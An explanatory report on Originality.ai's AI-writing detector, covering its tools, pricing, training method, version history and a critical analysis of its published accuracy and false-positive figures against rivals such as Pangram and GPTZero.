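# Originality.ai's AI-text detector: product, model versions and accuracy claims

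## What Originality.ai sells, to whom and at what price

Originality.ai, a Canadian company in Collingwood, Ontario, sells software that estimates how much of a text an AI model wrote. The company bundles this AI detector, its main product, with a plagiarism checker, a fact checker and several tools for grading and tidying prose. It charges for most of these tools by the word. Its core customers publish on the web or pay other people to write for them.

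Jonathan Gillham founded Originality.ai with Conor Watt, its chief technology officer. Gillham had earlier built and sold a content marketing agency, which produced articles for other companies' websites. Originality.ai's *About* page says he used generative AI there at scale before most of the industry had heard of it. The detector went on sale on 26 November 2022, four days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it initially had to detect text from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. Gillham's *A History of AI Detectors* (2026) lists the intended buyers as publishers, agencies and search engine optimisation (SEO) teams, which try to get web pages ranked high in Google. These buyers wanted to know whether a person had written the work they were paying for.

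In an early interview, TechBullion's *Originality.AI Develops AI Content Detection for GPT-3 and ChatGPT*, Gillham said that Google did not want to rank AI text that added no value and had algorithms to find it. A site owner whose income depended on search traffic therefore ran a risk each time a freelancer used a chatbot without saying so. He named a second group of customers, people buying whole websites, for whom the articles are much of what they pay for. Gillham knew that market because he also ran Motion Invest, a brokerage for such sites. He did not oppose AI writing, but when he launched Originality.ai on the startup forum Product Hunt in January 2023, Gillham (2023) argued that the publisher who pays for the text should decide whether to use it, not the writer.

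### False positives, false negatives and the threshold

When a publisher relies on a detector, a false positive (human-written text flagged as AI) harms an innocent writer, while a false negative (AI-written text passed as human) means the publisher pays for work nobody did. Which error is more common depends partly on the threshold, the score above which a text counts as AI.

Suppose an editor scans 200 articles, 100 by people and 100 by an AI model, and treats any score above 50 as AI. Two of the human articles score above 50 and ten of the AI articles score below it. The false positive rate is 2%, and the specificity, the share of human texts correctly passed, is 98%. The false negative rate is 10%, and the recall, the share of AI texts correctly flagged, is 90%. Raising the threshold to 80 might reduce the false positives to one but increase the false negatives to 20, even though the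 software is the same.

Accuracy, the share of all texts classified correctly, depends on the mix of human and AI texts tested. In the example at a threshold of 50, it is 94%, since the detector gets 188 of 200 right. Given 150 human articles and 50 AI ones, the same detector wrongly flags three and misses five, which raises its accuracy to 96% although its error rates haven't changed. Yet 3 of its 48 flags are now on human articles, compared with 2 of 92 before. An editor who drops freelancers over a flag should therefore ask for the false positive rate before the accuracy.

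On its homepage, *Accurate AI Detector*, Originality.ai advises customers to treat a score as one signal, look at drafts and writing history, and keep a human reviewer involved. It also warns that short texts and AI-assisted editing tools, including some Grammarly features, can cause false positives.

### The tools in the bundle

The AI checker accepts pasted text, an uploaded file or a web address, with a minimum of 100 words on the website and a maximum of 50,000. Since October 2026, users have had a choice of two models, 5.0 and 5.0 Max, which is slower and more expensive. The checker returns an AI score and a label (Likely Original, Mixed Writing or Likely AI), and highlights the sentences most likely to be AI-generated.

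The plagiarism checker compares a text with online material and returns the matching sources, which the user can export as formatted citations. The company advertises "up to 99.5%" accuracy for it. That figure comes from Gillham's *Originality.ai Plagiarism Checker V2* (2025), which tested the checker on 600 texts from public datasets, 200 for each of three kinds of plagiarism. The company counted a text as caught if more than a set share of it matched other sources, first 5% and then 15%.

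| Kind of plagiarism | Caught at the 5% threshold | Caught at the 15% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Global (a whole text taken from elsewhere) | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Patchwork (pieces of other texts stitched together) | 67.5% | 51.5% |
| Paraphrase | 41.0% | 27.6% |

The checker catches wholesale copying almost every time but misses most paraphrase. This is a problem for an agency, because a freelancer who steals an article has good reason to reword it. The three rivals in the test, Copyscape, Grammarly and PlagScan, did worse on every row, though PlagScan came within two points on wholesale copying. All 600 samples fall into the three kinds of plagiarism, so the test included no original texts. The company's accuracy figure therefore seems to be recall, and the test doesn't measure how often the checker wrongly flags an original article.

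The fact checker checks a text sentence by sentence, fetches web pages relevant to each claim, and marks the claim potentially true or potentially false, with an explanation and links. It does not handle opinions, is not multilingual, and avoids politics for now. The company's product page, *Fact & AI Hallucination Checker*, gives an overall accuracy of 86.69% and adds that users should not treat the tool as the final source of truth.

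Gillham's *AI Fact Checking Accuracy Study* (2025) gives the details behind that number. The company compared its checker with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, on three public collections of claims: 928 based on Wikipedia (from the FEVER dataset), 693 scientific ones (SciFact) and 3,017 that professional fact-checkers had investigated (AVeriTeC). GPT-5 scored 86.67% overall, about one claim in 4,638 behind Originality.ai. GPT-5 did better on the Wikipedia claims (99.6% to 97.8%) and the fact-checkers' claims (84.0% to 82.7%), while Originality.ai led by a wider margin on the scientific claims (88.7% to 80.8%).

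The company puts more emphasis on its recall, 83.5% against 77.0% for GPT-5. But a "positive" in this test is a true claim, so recall measures how often the checker recognises true claims as true, whereas an editor mostly wants to catch false ones. The published figures imply that Originality.ai's checker passed about 11% of false claims as true, compared with about 7% for GPT-5. The company also removed every claim that should be labelled "not enough evidence", because its checker can only answer true or false. Real articles contain many such claims, and accuracy on them could well be lower.

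The company describes its remaining editing tools but offers no comparable test of them. The readability checker uses sentence structure and word complexity to score the level of schooling a reader would need. The grammar and spelling checker highlights mistakes and suggests corrections. The content quality score rates a text Low, Good or High. The company's help article on the *Content Quality Score* describes the rating as a guess at how an editor or teacher would receive the piece, based on signals including readability, clarity, structure, depth and flow. The *Guideline Checker* compares a text with a house style that the customer writes, or with presets "inspired" by the APA, Chicago, Associated Press and Canadian Press manuals, and returns a score, highlights and suggestions. The company wrote the presets and disclaims any link with the four publishers.

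Deep Scan is a paid second pass for English texts that the AI checker has labeled Likely AI. It highlights the passages responsible, explains what triggered the flag, and gives tips and examples for rewriting them. The company calls this tutoring. In the launch post, Gillham's *Deep Scan*, it calls humanizers, tools that rewrite AI text so that detectors take it for human writing, unethical, and it sells none. Deep Scan differs in that a person does the rewriting. This difference matters for a writer whose own prose was wrongly flagged, but less for someone who started from a chatbot draft, because the company promises in the same post that a text revised this way "will be identified as human".

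The browser extension addresses false positives differently, by showing how a text was written. It works in Chrome, Edge and Firefox, and inside Google Docs it uses the document's revision history to replay the writing character by character. According to the company's help article on the *Chrome Extension*, a reviewer also sees how many times the writer pasted text and where, who contributed and in what proportion, and a Human Typing Score. The score is based on the timing between keystrokes, bursts, pastes and corrections, and is meant to expose programs that imitate typing. A freelancer can send all this to an editor as a read-only report. The extension is probably the most useful part of the bundle for an accused writer, provided the writer drafted in Google Docs.

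Customers can also run scans from the course software Moodle, from AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, or from their own software through an API. The WordPress plugin, *Originality.ai AI Checker*, closed permanently on 2 July 2026 at its author's request.

### Plans, credits and what they buy

Originality.ai bills in credits, and one credit pays for a standard AI scan of 100 words. Its pricing page, *All-in-One Plan*, offered these plans on 20 November 2026, in US dollars:

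| | Free | Pro | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, paid monthly | $0 | $14.95 | $179 |
| Price per month, paid yearly | – | $12.95 | $136.58 |
| Credits | 100, once | 2,000 a month | 15,000 a month |
| Extra team seat, per month (paid yearly) | – | $9.95 ($8.62) | $24.95 ($19.04) |
| Scan history | – | 30 days | 1 year |
| API access | No | No | Yes |

A comparison chart further down the same page still listed an older free tier of three scans a day. The homepage also lists the 100 credits.

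Enterprise credits cost more than Pro credits, about 1.2 cents each compared with 0.75 cents at the monthly rates. The higher price also covers API access, a longer history and priority support.

How much text a credit covers depends on the model. The rates below come from Gillham's *Introducing Originality.ai 5.0 and 5.0 Max* (2026), and the last column shows what a month of Pro buys at those rates.

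| Scan | Credits per 100 words | Words for 2,000 credits |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 1 | 200,000 |
| 5.0 with Deep Scan | 5 | 40,000 |
| 5.0 Max | 10 | 20,000 |
| 5.0 Max with Deep Scan | 50 | 4,000 |

A plagiarism check adds another credit per 100 words. An agency that receives 100 articles of 1,500 words each month would use 1,500 credits to scan them all with 5.0, which fits in a Pro plan. Adding plagiarism checks doubles that to 3,000, more than the plan includes. Scanning the articles with 5.0 Max instead uses 15,000 credits, the whole Enterprise allowance. The company recommends Max for high-stakes decisions, and accusing a writer is surely one of those, so it makes sense to save credits by screening with 5.0 and using Max only for doubtful cases.

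Some billing rules and default settings can raise the bill. The company rounds credit charges up, so a 1,000-word text with AI and plagiarism checks costs 20 credits and a 1,001-word text costs 21, according to the help article *How Many Words Does A Credit Scan?* Mohamed Ezz, who runs the marketing and AI agency MPG ONE, found the plagiarism check ticked by default on every new scan when he used the app on 31 October 2026 for *Is Originality AI Accurate?* (2026). Customers are also charged automatically for more credits when their balance runs low, unless they switch this off, according to the company's *API Documentation and Guide*. Some customers seem to have been surprised by charges, since the help centre has an article entitled "Just Billed $X? Here's What Happened".

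Many reviews mention a pay-as-you-go pack of 3,000 credits for $30, valid for two years. EliteContentMarketer's discount page, *Originality.ai Coupon Code 2026*, still advertised it on 6 October 2026. By 31 October the pricing page no longer listed the pack among its plans, and it had not returned by 20 November. Every plan, including the free one, still lists "Buy more credits", but the public plan list doesn't give a price for them. These credits last two years, while a subscriber's monthly credits expire at the end of the month. The launch post for 5.0 values a credit at one cent, the same rate as the old pack, so the price may well be unchanged, but a buyer can't be sure the $30 pack is still available unless it appears at the checkout.

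### The pitch to publishers and agencies

Originality.ai advertises its tools on its pricing page as helping website owners, content marketers, writers and publishers "hit Publish with Integrity". Its marketing now includes schools and students too, but the company still labels its most expensive plan "Ideal for agencies & publishers". Lambert's *Originality.ai 2025* (2026), a review of the year by the company's marketing director, also describes its attendance at SEO conferences in 2025.

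Several features are useful mainly to businesses that handle other people's writing. An account owner can assign roles to team members and cap the credits each may use. Editors can share a report with a client or a writer by link or PDF. Bulk Scan, which the company describes in *Scan an Entire Website or Dataset Easily*, accepts a spreadsheet, a website address or a sitemap (a file listing a site's pages), up to 6 megabytes in all. It shows an estimate of the credits needed, then runs up to six checks on each item. Gillham promised website buyers this tool in his first interviews, when they had to test a site one article at a time.

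The testimonials also come largely from people in web publishing and SEO. Gael Breton of Authority Hacker, a site that teaches web publishing, writes that the tool often "tells the right story" even when humans have edited AI text. The SEO consultant Glenn Gabe calls it a go-to detector, and Spencer Haws, who writes about building websites, praises it for spotting text from Jasper, an AI copywriting service. Many of the endorsements concern Jasper or the first ChatGPT models, so they don't show how well the 5.0 models work.

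Two of them bring up false positives. Andy Belov recommends watching a writer's scores over time rather than relying on a single scan, "because of false positives". Ryan Cunningham reports that many of his writers tested positive without having used AI. These are false positives by the definition above, but he counts them in the tool's favour because he says the writing was unoriginal anyway.

Praise on other websites may be biased, because Originality.ai pays commission to bloggers and other site owners who refer paying customers. Its help index, *Info About Originality*, describes this affiliate programme. EliteContentMarketer, for example, discloses that it earns a commission on some of its links.

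Originality.ai's homepage displays a row of logos from Harvard University, The Guardian, The New York Times, Reuters, Walmart and AT&T. The same row appears on the Bulk Scan page under the words "Trusted By Industry Leaders". Originality.ai does not say beside the logos whether any of these organisations holds a subscription, once ran a trial, or has a single employee with an account.

Press coverage accounts for some of the names. The Guardian had Originality.ai run its detector on four samples from mushroom-foraging books on Amazon that looked AI-written. The New York Times item that the company quotes is about the detection business in general. The company doesn't explain why Harvard, Walmart and AT&T are listed. The smaller listed names, such as the website marketplace Flippa and the SEO firm Diggity Marketing, are the sort of business the product was made for. Another is Motion Invest,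 the brokerage that Gillham co-founded.

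## How the detector scores a text, and what each version changed

Originality.ai's detector is a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. For most of the product's life the categories were human and AI writing, and version 5.0 added a third for text that mixes the two. Epoch AI, a research group that ran the detector alongside two rivals in 2026, describes it as supervised, meaning that it learned from texts already labelled with the correct category.

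### How the classifier learns

The company trains the detector in two stages, according to Gillham's *How Does AI Content Detection Work?* In the first, it built its own language model on the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's chatbots, and trained it on 160 gigabytes of text. The technique resembles ELECTRA, a published method that trains two models together. The generator fills gaps in a real sentence with plausible words, so that "the editor rejected the draft" might become "the editor approved the draft". The discriminator then classifies each word as original or replaced. The company keeps the discriminator as its language model, which seems a sensible choice for a detector because the discriminator was trained to distinguish machine-generated words from the original ones.

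The company also compared several architectures. A model that reads the words on both sides of each word detected AI text better than a model of the same size built to generate text. Larger models did better, but the company had to keep the model small enough to return a result quickly.

In the second stage, called fine-tuning, the model learns from millions of labelled samples. The human-written samples come from a variety of sources, and the company cleans them before use. It generates the AI samples itself with many models, some of which it trains further on human text so that their output reads more naturally. This gives the classifier harder examples, close to the boundary between human and AI text.

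The company also varies how the models pick their words. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, then draws one. Top-k sampling limits the draw to a fixed number of the most likely words, while nucleus sampling limits it to the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a set total, such as 90%. The temperature setting makes unlikely words more or less common. Gillham expects text from nucleus sampling to be harder to detect than text from top-k, so a classifier trained on only one kind might fail to detect the other.

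When a customer submits an article, the trained model reads all of it and returns a score. A separate model then colours the sentences, dark red for likely AI and dark green for likely human, so the red sentences may not add up exactly to the percentage at the top of the report.

### Detectors that measure predictability

Other detectors measure how predictable the wording is. They run a text through a language model and record the probability the model assigns to each word, given the words before it. Perplexity summarises these probabilities. If their geometric mean is one in 20, the perplexity is 20. The detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI, because chatbots tend to choose likely words. Many also measure burstiness, which is how much the predictability varies across the text. Epoch AI says that GPTZero, a competitor, relies on both.

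This method takes little computation and needs no labelled examples of AI text. But people also write predictable prose, particularly in formal or formulaic genres, and changing a few words in a chatbot's draft can make it less predictable. Originality.ai makes both criticisms in its marketing. A classifier, by contrast, can use any pattern that separates human from AI text in its training data, including patterns no one has named.

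These patterns go out of date. Gillham's *Why AI Detection Matters and How to Measure It* acknowledges that detectors of this type cost more to train and run, and that they can lag behind the newest AI models until someone retrains them. Originality.ai tests its detector on new models as they appear to decide whether to retrain it, which accounts for many of its releases.

### What the company keeps private

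Gillham and Watt hired developers to build the detector. When it launched, Gillham told SiliconANGLE (2022) that he didn't know exactly how it worked, though he knew how often it had been right in tests. This is a common limitation, because nobody can easily tell from a large neural network's internal numbers why it produced a given result. The company still warns that the patterns behind a flag don't translate into a simple list of reasons, yet it sells Deep Scan, a feature that explains what triggered a flag. Those explanations are probably better treated as editing advice than as a record of how the classifier reached its score.

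The technical explanation leaves out the model's size in parameters, the sources of the human texts and the mix of writing types in the training data. Gillham first published it for a model earlier than 5.0, according to a note at the top. He has since updated parts of it, but it isn't clear how much of the two-stage recipe still applies. *Why AI Detection Matters and How to Measure It*, which covers 5.0, adds that the training data now includes known mixed texts and that the system combines several models. Originality.ai hasn't published how 5.0 and 5.0 Max differ, apart from their speed, price and test results.

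The company advertises its detector as patented, but its two US patents add little about how it scores a text. Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents All Time* lists patent 12,253,988, "Text analysis and verification methods and systems", with a date of 18 March 2025 and Gillham and Watt as inventors. It covers the bundle of text checks as a single system. The summary in Gillham's *Originality.ai Patented Breakthrough Technology* has one short line on AI detection and no explanation of how it works. Patent 12,705,435, granted in August 2026, covers fact-checking, although Gillham's biography on the company's site says that both patents cover AI detection technology.

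### Versions 1.1 to 3.0.2

The dates below come from the release history in *Why AI Detection Matters and How to Measure It*. A dash means the history gives no retirement date for that release.

| Version | Released | Main purpose or change | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (beta) | November 2022 | Detect GPT-3 and earlier models | – |
| 1.4 | April 2023 | Detect ChatGPT, GPT-4 and paraphrased AI text | – |
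| 2.0 Standard | August 2023 | Flag fewer human texts | By September 2024 |
| 3.0 Turbo | February 2024 | Detect newer models | – |
| 1.0.0 Lite | July 2024 | Tolerate light AI editing | September 2026 |
| 2.0.1 Standard (beta) | July 2024 | Improve on 2.0 | By September 2024 |
| 3.0.1 Turbo | October 2024 | Resist attempts to evade detection | – |
| Multilingual 2.0.0 | May 2025 | Cover 30 languages | October 2026 |
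| 1.0.1 Lite | June 2025 | Catch text from humanizers | – |
| 1.0.2 Lite | September 2025 | Keep up with new models | September 2026 |
| 3.0.2 Turbo | September 2025 | Catch more humanizers, flag fewer human texts | September 2026 |
| 0.0.5 Academic | September 2025 | Check science and technology coursework | September 2026 |
| 4.0 AI Allowance | July 2026 | Let the user set a limit on AI text | October 2026 |
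| 5.0 and 5.0 Max | October 2026 | Estimate the share of AI text | Current |

Version numbers don't reliably show which model is newer, because each product line had its own numbering. Lite 1.0.0, for example, came out five months after Turbo 3.0.

Early releases mostly dealt with evasion. A freelancer could get an AI-generated article past version 1.1 by running it through a paraphrasing tool. The company trained 1.4 to catch this and added more human text to its training data to reduce false positives. False positives then became the main concern. Between 1.4 and 2.0 the team built many models that were slightly better at catching AI, but held them back until one materially reduced the number of human texts flagged. With 2.0 the company also released a public test dataset and a tool for comparing detectors. For Turbo 3.0 it added newer models to the training, including Grok, Mixtral, GPT-4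 Turbo, Gemini and Claude 2, and the false positive rate hardly changed.

By 2024 many writers were using AI grammar tools to correct their own prose, and a detector could flag their work as a result. Whether that was an error depended on the customer. A publisher who had forbidden all use of AI wanted the flag, but one who only wanted to avoid paying for chatbot articles would call it a false positive.

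The company responded by selling two models. Lite tolerated light AI editing, such as Grammarly's spelling and grammar suggestions, while Turbo was for buyers who allowed none. The press release *Originality.ai Announces New AI Detection Models* (2024) presents Lite as a way to tell lightly edited text from fully generated text and recommends it for academia. Customers preferred Lite to the updated Standard model released the same day, and the company dropped Standard within about two months.

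The older edition of Gillham's *Is That Text AI or Not* explains how the company classified text that combined human and AI work. Human writing still counted as human if the author had used AI only for research or had let it change about 5% of the text. Human writing that AI had heavily edited counted as AI, and so did AI writing that a person had edited. Gillham gave no figure for "heavily", so the guide doesn't specify how far above 5% the changes had to go before human writing counted as AI.

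The remaining two lines were the multilingual model, which covered languages other than English, and Academic. The company's guide *What Is Originality.ai's Academic Model for Students and Teachers?* reserves Academic for science, technology, engineering and mathematics assignments, including code and formulas. For English or history essays, it recommends Lite or Turbo, depending on whether the teacher allows AI corrections.

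### AI Allowance

With AI Allowance, users chose how much AI writing to accept (0%, 5%, 15%, 25% or 40%) instead of choosing a model, and the detector labelled the text Original or Likely AI based on that limit. According to the company's *API Documentation and Guide*, a text passes at the 15% setting if 15% or less of it is AI-written. The guide describes 15% as suitable for light grammar corrections and 40% as allowing hybrid content but not a fully generated text.

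The company described the change in two ways. The release history lists AI Allowance as version 4.0, "a new, smarter way to detect AI". The help article *AI Allowance Model* says that it "does not change the underlying detection technology" and only adjusts how the results are interpreted. These could both be true if 4.0 was a new model and the five settings were five thresholds applied to its output, though the company never said so explicitly. The speed-limit comparison suggests this explanation, since a limit on the amount of AI text requires an estimate of that amount, and Lite and Turbo reported only a degree of confidence.

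The detector flagged about as many AI-polished essays at the 15% setting as at 0%, but far fewer at higher settings. Gillham's *What AI Detector Is Most Similar to Turnitin?* reports the company's scans of 100 student essays that people had written and AI had then polished. The 0%, 5% and 15% settings each flagged between 92 and 95 of them, the 25% setting flagged 58, and the 40% setting flagged 11. At 40%, the detector still flagged all 100 essays in a separate set written entirely by AI, and none of 100 written entirely by people.

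On 25 August 2026 the company mapped the old models to the new settings for everyone using its API, including customers who had never chosen an allowance. Requests for Lite or Academic now got a 15% allowance and requests for Turbo got 5%, while the multilingual model stayed the same. The company had emailed these customers beforehand, and their software could still request "lite" or "turbo". Oddly, Turbo, the model for buyers who allowed no AI, became 5% rather than 0%. The 5% and 15% settings gave nearly the same results for polished essays, so a publisher who relied on Lite to be lenient may have needed 25% or 40% instead.

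### From a confidence score to a share of the text

The company withdrew AI Allowance after about three months. Versions 5.0 and 5.0 Max don't have a limit for users to set. They estimate how much of a text is AI writing and assign one of three labels: Likely Original below 10%, Mixed Writing from 10% to 80%, and Likely AI above 80%. They also recognise the language automatically, which made the separate multilingual model unnecessary.

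The meaning of the percentage changed. On an old Lite or Turbo report, "60% AI" meant that the model classified the text as AI-written with 60% confidence, so the article could have been entirely AI-written or entirely human-written. On a 5.0 report, "60% AI" means that AI wrote roughly three fifths of the text, or 900 words of a 1,500-word article. An editor who read the old score as a share of the text could have accused a writer of generating 900 words when the model had only weakly classified the article as AI-written.

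The old score measured confidence, but it still needed careful interpretation. Sebastian Raschka, who explains how to build such a detector in his newsletter *Ahead of AI*, points out that the score is the classifier's estimate based on its training data, not a general probability that AI wrote the text. Suppose a well-calibrated classifier trained on equal numbers of human and AI texts gives an article a score of 60%, which is odds of 3 to 2 in favour of AI. If only one in ten of an agency's articles is AI-written, the odds before the scan were 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 1.5 gives 1 to 6, or a probability of about 14% that AI wrote the article.

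The new score is easier to understand, but it no longer indicates how confident the model is. Some of the company's documentation still refers to confidence. The current edition of *Is That Text AI or Not* explains the score as a share of AI involvement, but a table further down calls it an indication of confidence. *How Does AI Content Detection Work?* also describes the shades of green in the sentence highlighting as levels of confidence. An Enterprise account keeps its scans for a year, so for now it may hold both old and new reports, in which the same percentage means different things.

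Originality.ai also doesn't define exactly what it counts as AI text. If a chatbot replaces one paragraph in five, the AI share is clearly about 20%. If it changes a few words in every sentence, the share could be small or close to 100%, depending on whether an edited sentence counts in full. *EditLens* (2025), a research paper on the same problem, measures how similar an edited text is to its original and trains a model to predict the amount of change from the edited version alone. For its launch test, described in *Introducing Originality.ai 5.0 and 5.0 Max*, Originality.ai defined a mixed document by the proportion of characters that came from AI, using the same 10% and 80% limits as its labels. This suggests that it may count the amount of AI text rather than measure the degree of editing.

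### One article under four systems

The table uses the example of a freelancer who writes a 1,500-word article and has a chatbot rewrite a fifth of it. It shows the label each system should give the article if the system works as the company describes.

| System | Rule | Expected label |
|---|---|---|
| Lite | Light AI editing passes, heavy editing does not | Probably Likely AI |
| Turbo | No AI editing passes | Likely AI |
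| AI Allowance at 15% | Up to 15% AI passes | Likely AI |
| 5.0 | 10% to 80% AI is mixed | Mixed Writing |

Lite's result is the hardest to predict. It seems more likely than not that Lite would have flagged the article, because a fifth is above both the 5% that the company called light editing and the 15% to which it later mapped Lite. But Lite's score was a measure of confidence, so it could have been 30% or 90%. Turbo should have flagged the article more readily. Under AI Allowance, the result depended on the limit the customer chose, since the article would fail at 15% and pass at 25%. With 5.0, the report should show about 20%, and the editor decides whether that is acceptable.

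This assumes that the detector identifies the rewritten passages. In the company's own test of 1,000 mixed documents, version 5.0 labelled 83% of them mixed and most of the rest human. An estimate of half the true figure would put this article on the 10% boundary.

The new labels are also stricter than Lite's nominal limit and looser than Turbo's. If the chatbot had rewritten 180 words, or 12%, the article would pass a 15% allowance, but 5.0 should label it mixed. If it had rewritten 120 words, or 8%, Turbo or a 5% allowance should flag the article, but 5.0 should label it Likely Original. A publisher who allows no AI text therefore has to check the percentage, because an article of this length can contain nearly 150 words of it and still be labelled Likely Original.

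## The accuracy figures the company publishes

Originality.ai has published an accuracy figure for almost every version of its detector, usually 98% or 99%. Most of the figures below come from the release history in *Why AI Detection Matters and How to Measure It*. Only the last row describes models customers can still use.

| Version | Released | Claimed accuracy | Claimed false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
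| 3.0 Turbo | February 2024 | 98.8% on the company's hardest test set | 2.8% |
| 1.0.0 Lite | July 2024 | 98% | Under 1% |
| 3.0.1 Turbo | October 2024 | 99%+ | Under 3% |
| Multilingual 2.0.0 | May 2025 | 97.8% | 2.4% |
| 1.0.1 Lite | June 2025 | 99%+ | 0.5% |
| 1.0.2 Lite | September 2025 | 99% | 0.5% |
| 3.0.2 Turbo | September 2025 | 99%+, and up to 97% on humanized text | 1.5% |
| 0.0.5 Academic | September 2025 | 99%+ | Under 1% |
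| 4.0 AI Allowance | July 2026 | 99%+ at the 15% setting | "Low", no figure |
| 5.0 and 5.0 Max | October 2026 | 99%+ | Differs by benchmark |

"Accuracy" seems to mean different things in different rows. The multilingual model missed 1.99% of AI texts and flagged 2.4% of human ones. Those error rates average 2.2%, so its 97.8% is the share of all texts classified correctly in an evenly split test. For Lite, the April 2026 version of the homepage, *Most Accurate AI Detector*, advertised "99% accurate at detecting AI content", which sounds more like recall, the share of AI texts caught. Turbo's "up to 97%" on humanized text is its best result, so its average must have been lower unless it scored the same on every humanizer.

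According to the same homepage, the company counts a flag on human writing edited by AI as a true positive, so the false positive rates exclude such writing.

The company published two false-positive rates for Turbo 3.0.2. The release history and the homepage gave 1.5%, while the *Originality.ai API Documentation and Guide* still gave "under 5%" in September 2026. Both can be true, but an agency that receives 100 human-written articles a month would expect one or two false flags based on the first figure and as many as five based on the second. Epoch AI found a rate of about 4% when it tested this version.

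The release history gives no rate for AI Allowance, but the company published one elsewhere. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested two competitors, Pangram and GPTZero, on abstracts of academic papers. Originality.ai then ran the same abstracts through AI Allowance at the 15% setting and compared the results with Pangram's. Gillham reports in *AI Detection Accuracy Studies* (2026) that AI Allowance wrongly flagged 7 of 228 abstracts (3.1%) from before the chatbot era, while Pangram flagged none.

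The company presents that comparison as a win because AI Allowance had a higher F1 score, 99.6% against 91.7%. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. Most of the gap came from abstracts that people wrote and AI then revised, which the test counted as AI. Without them, the scores were 99.4% and 98.7%.

### Results on new AI models

The company's tests on newly released AI models are probably more relevant to a publisher than the headline figures, because a freelancer is likely to use a current chatbot. The older detectors also scored lower in these tests. Lite scored 96% on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in *Is GPT-5.1 Content Detectable?*. In *Is Claude Opus 4.7 Content Detectable?*, Lite scored 94% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Turbo scored 97%.

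Gillham's *Is GPT-5.6 (Luna, Sol, Terra) Content Detectable?* (2026) describes the company's July 2026 test of its detectors on text from three versions of GPT-5.6, none of which it had used in training. The company collected 5,000 human texts, including blogs, reviews and news, and had GPT-5.6 write a counterpart to each. Across the three versions, Lite scored 96% or 97%, Academic 97%, and Turbo between 97% and 99%. Only AI Allowance scored above 99% on all three.

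That is a sensible design, but the company published only the accuracy, not the two error rates. If the figure covers both halves of the test and Lite wrongly flagged 0.5% of human texts, as advertised, then 97% accuracy implies 94.5% recall, meaning Lite missed about one AI text in 18.

Gillham's *Is GPT-6 Content Detectable?* (2026) reports that in the next test, AI Allowance caught 999 of 1,000 texts from GPT-6 Astra and all 1,000 from GPT-6.1 Sol. This recall is impressive, particularly since some of the prompts asked for text that would be hard to detect. But as the company notes, this test had no human control group and did not measure false positives, so the results don't show how many human writers the same setting would wrongly flag.

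### The 5.0 benchmarks

The company published much more detail for its current models. In *Introducing Originality.ai 5.0 and 5.0 Max*, it gives percentages and sample sizes for public test sets, which together yield the approximate number of errors. These are the results on human writing:

| Test set | Human texts | Wrongly flagged by 5.0 | Wrongly flagged by 5.0 Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE 2.0 | 25,996 | 12 | 11 |
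| ELLIPSE | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| PELIC | 5,000 | 3 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | 495 | 0 | 0 |
| University of Chicago | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Liang TOEFL | 91 | 1 | 0 |

Version 5.0 made 16 errors in 36,982 texts, or about one in 2,300. All but 895 of the texts are student writing. PERSUADE contains essays by American school pupils, and ELLIPSE, PELIC and the TOEFL set contain work by people learning English. The detector made four errors in the 10,091 texts by English learners, which is a strong result because critics often accuse detectors of flagging these writers unfairly. However, the company says in *Why AI Detection Matters and How to Measure It* that false positive rates are still too high for schools to discipline students on a score alone.

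The company doesn't say whether a human text labelled Mixed Writing counts as an error. If only Likely AI counts, wholly human work could score 60% without being counted as an error in the table. The company points out the same gap in GPTZero's published results.

Results from the smaller samples are also very uncertain. With one error in 91 TOEFL essays, the actual false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. On this set, 5.0 and 5.0 Max differ by a single essay, which is too little to justify paying ten times as much.

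On AI writing, the two models made these errors:

| Test set | AI texts | Missed by 5.0 | Missed by 5.0 Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Chicago | 1,600 | 37 | 32 |
| Epoch AI | 594 | 4 | 4 |
| MELD-eval | 3,200 | 0 | 0 |
| DetectRL-X | 2,400 | 0 | 0 |

Version 5.0 missed 37 of the Chicago texts, for a recall of 97.69%, and 5.0 Max reached 98.00%. When the 400 human texts from the same source are included, 5.0's accuracy is about 98.2%, below the advertised "99%+". Its recall across all four sets does meet that figure, at 99.5%. The pooled recall is higher because 5.0 missed none of the 5,600 texts from MELD-eval and DetectRL-X, although half of the MELD-eval texts had been altered to make detection harder.

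The company publishes results for GPTZero 4o and Pangram 4 beside its own. Pangram equals or beats 5.0 on every set of human texts, and its recall on the Chicago texts is 100%. The company warns that the results on AI texts come from separate evaluations with different samples and scoring rules. Pangram's Chicago figure uses a threshold that allows 1% false positives, while its Epoch AI figure counts the label "AI-Assisted" as a miss. The samples of human writing often differ too. Pangram tested 15,005 PELIC texts and Originality.ai tested 5,000. Small differences between the companies' results therefore don't establish a ranking, but the table does not support the claim that 5.0 is the most accurate detector on purely human text.

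### Humanized text

Originality.ai's models scored highest in the company's own comparison on humanized text. The test used 420 AI texts from HumanizerBench, 30 from each of 14 humanizers. Version 5.0 detected 376 (89.5%) and 5.0 Max detected 388 (92.4%), compared with 348 for Pangram 4 and 151 for GPTZero 4o. The company retested its own models but took the competitors' results from the benchmark's October 2026 publication.

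The company acknowledges that none of the 420 texts was written by a human, so a program that labelled every text AI would have scored 100%. The result measures only recall, and it shows that 5.0 still misses roughly one humanized article in ten. In HumanizerBench's own November results, 5.0 detected 431 of 480, almost the same rate, so the company's retest seems reliable as a measure of recall.

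Competitors have published tests with very different rankings. GPTZero reports that its detector caught 93.5% of AI texts rewritten by more than 12 paraphrasing tools, while Originality.ai's Lite 1.0.2 caught 57.3% and Pangram 50.2%. GPTZero and Originality.ai tested different detector versions and used different rewriting tools, so both companies' results may be correct. But each company came first in the comparison it chose to publish, as buyers should expect.

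### Mixed writing

The most striking number in the launch post concerns text that combines human and AI work. On 1,000 such documents, the three detectors assigned these labels:

| Detector | Human | Mixed | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality.ai 5.0 | 152 | 829 | 19 |
| Originality.ai 5.0 Max | 93 | 901 | 6 |
| Pangram 4 | 776 | 224 | 0 |

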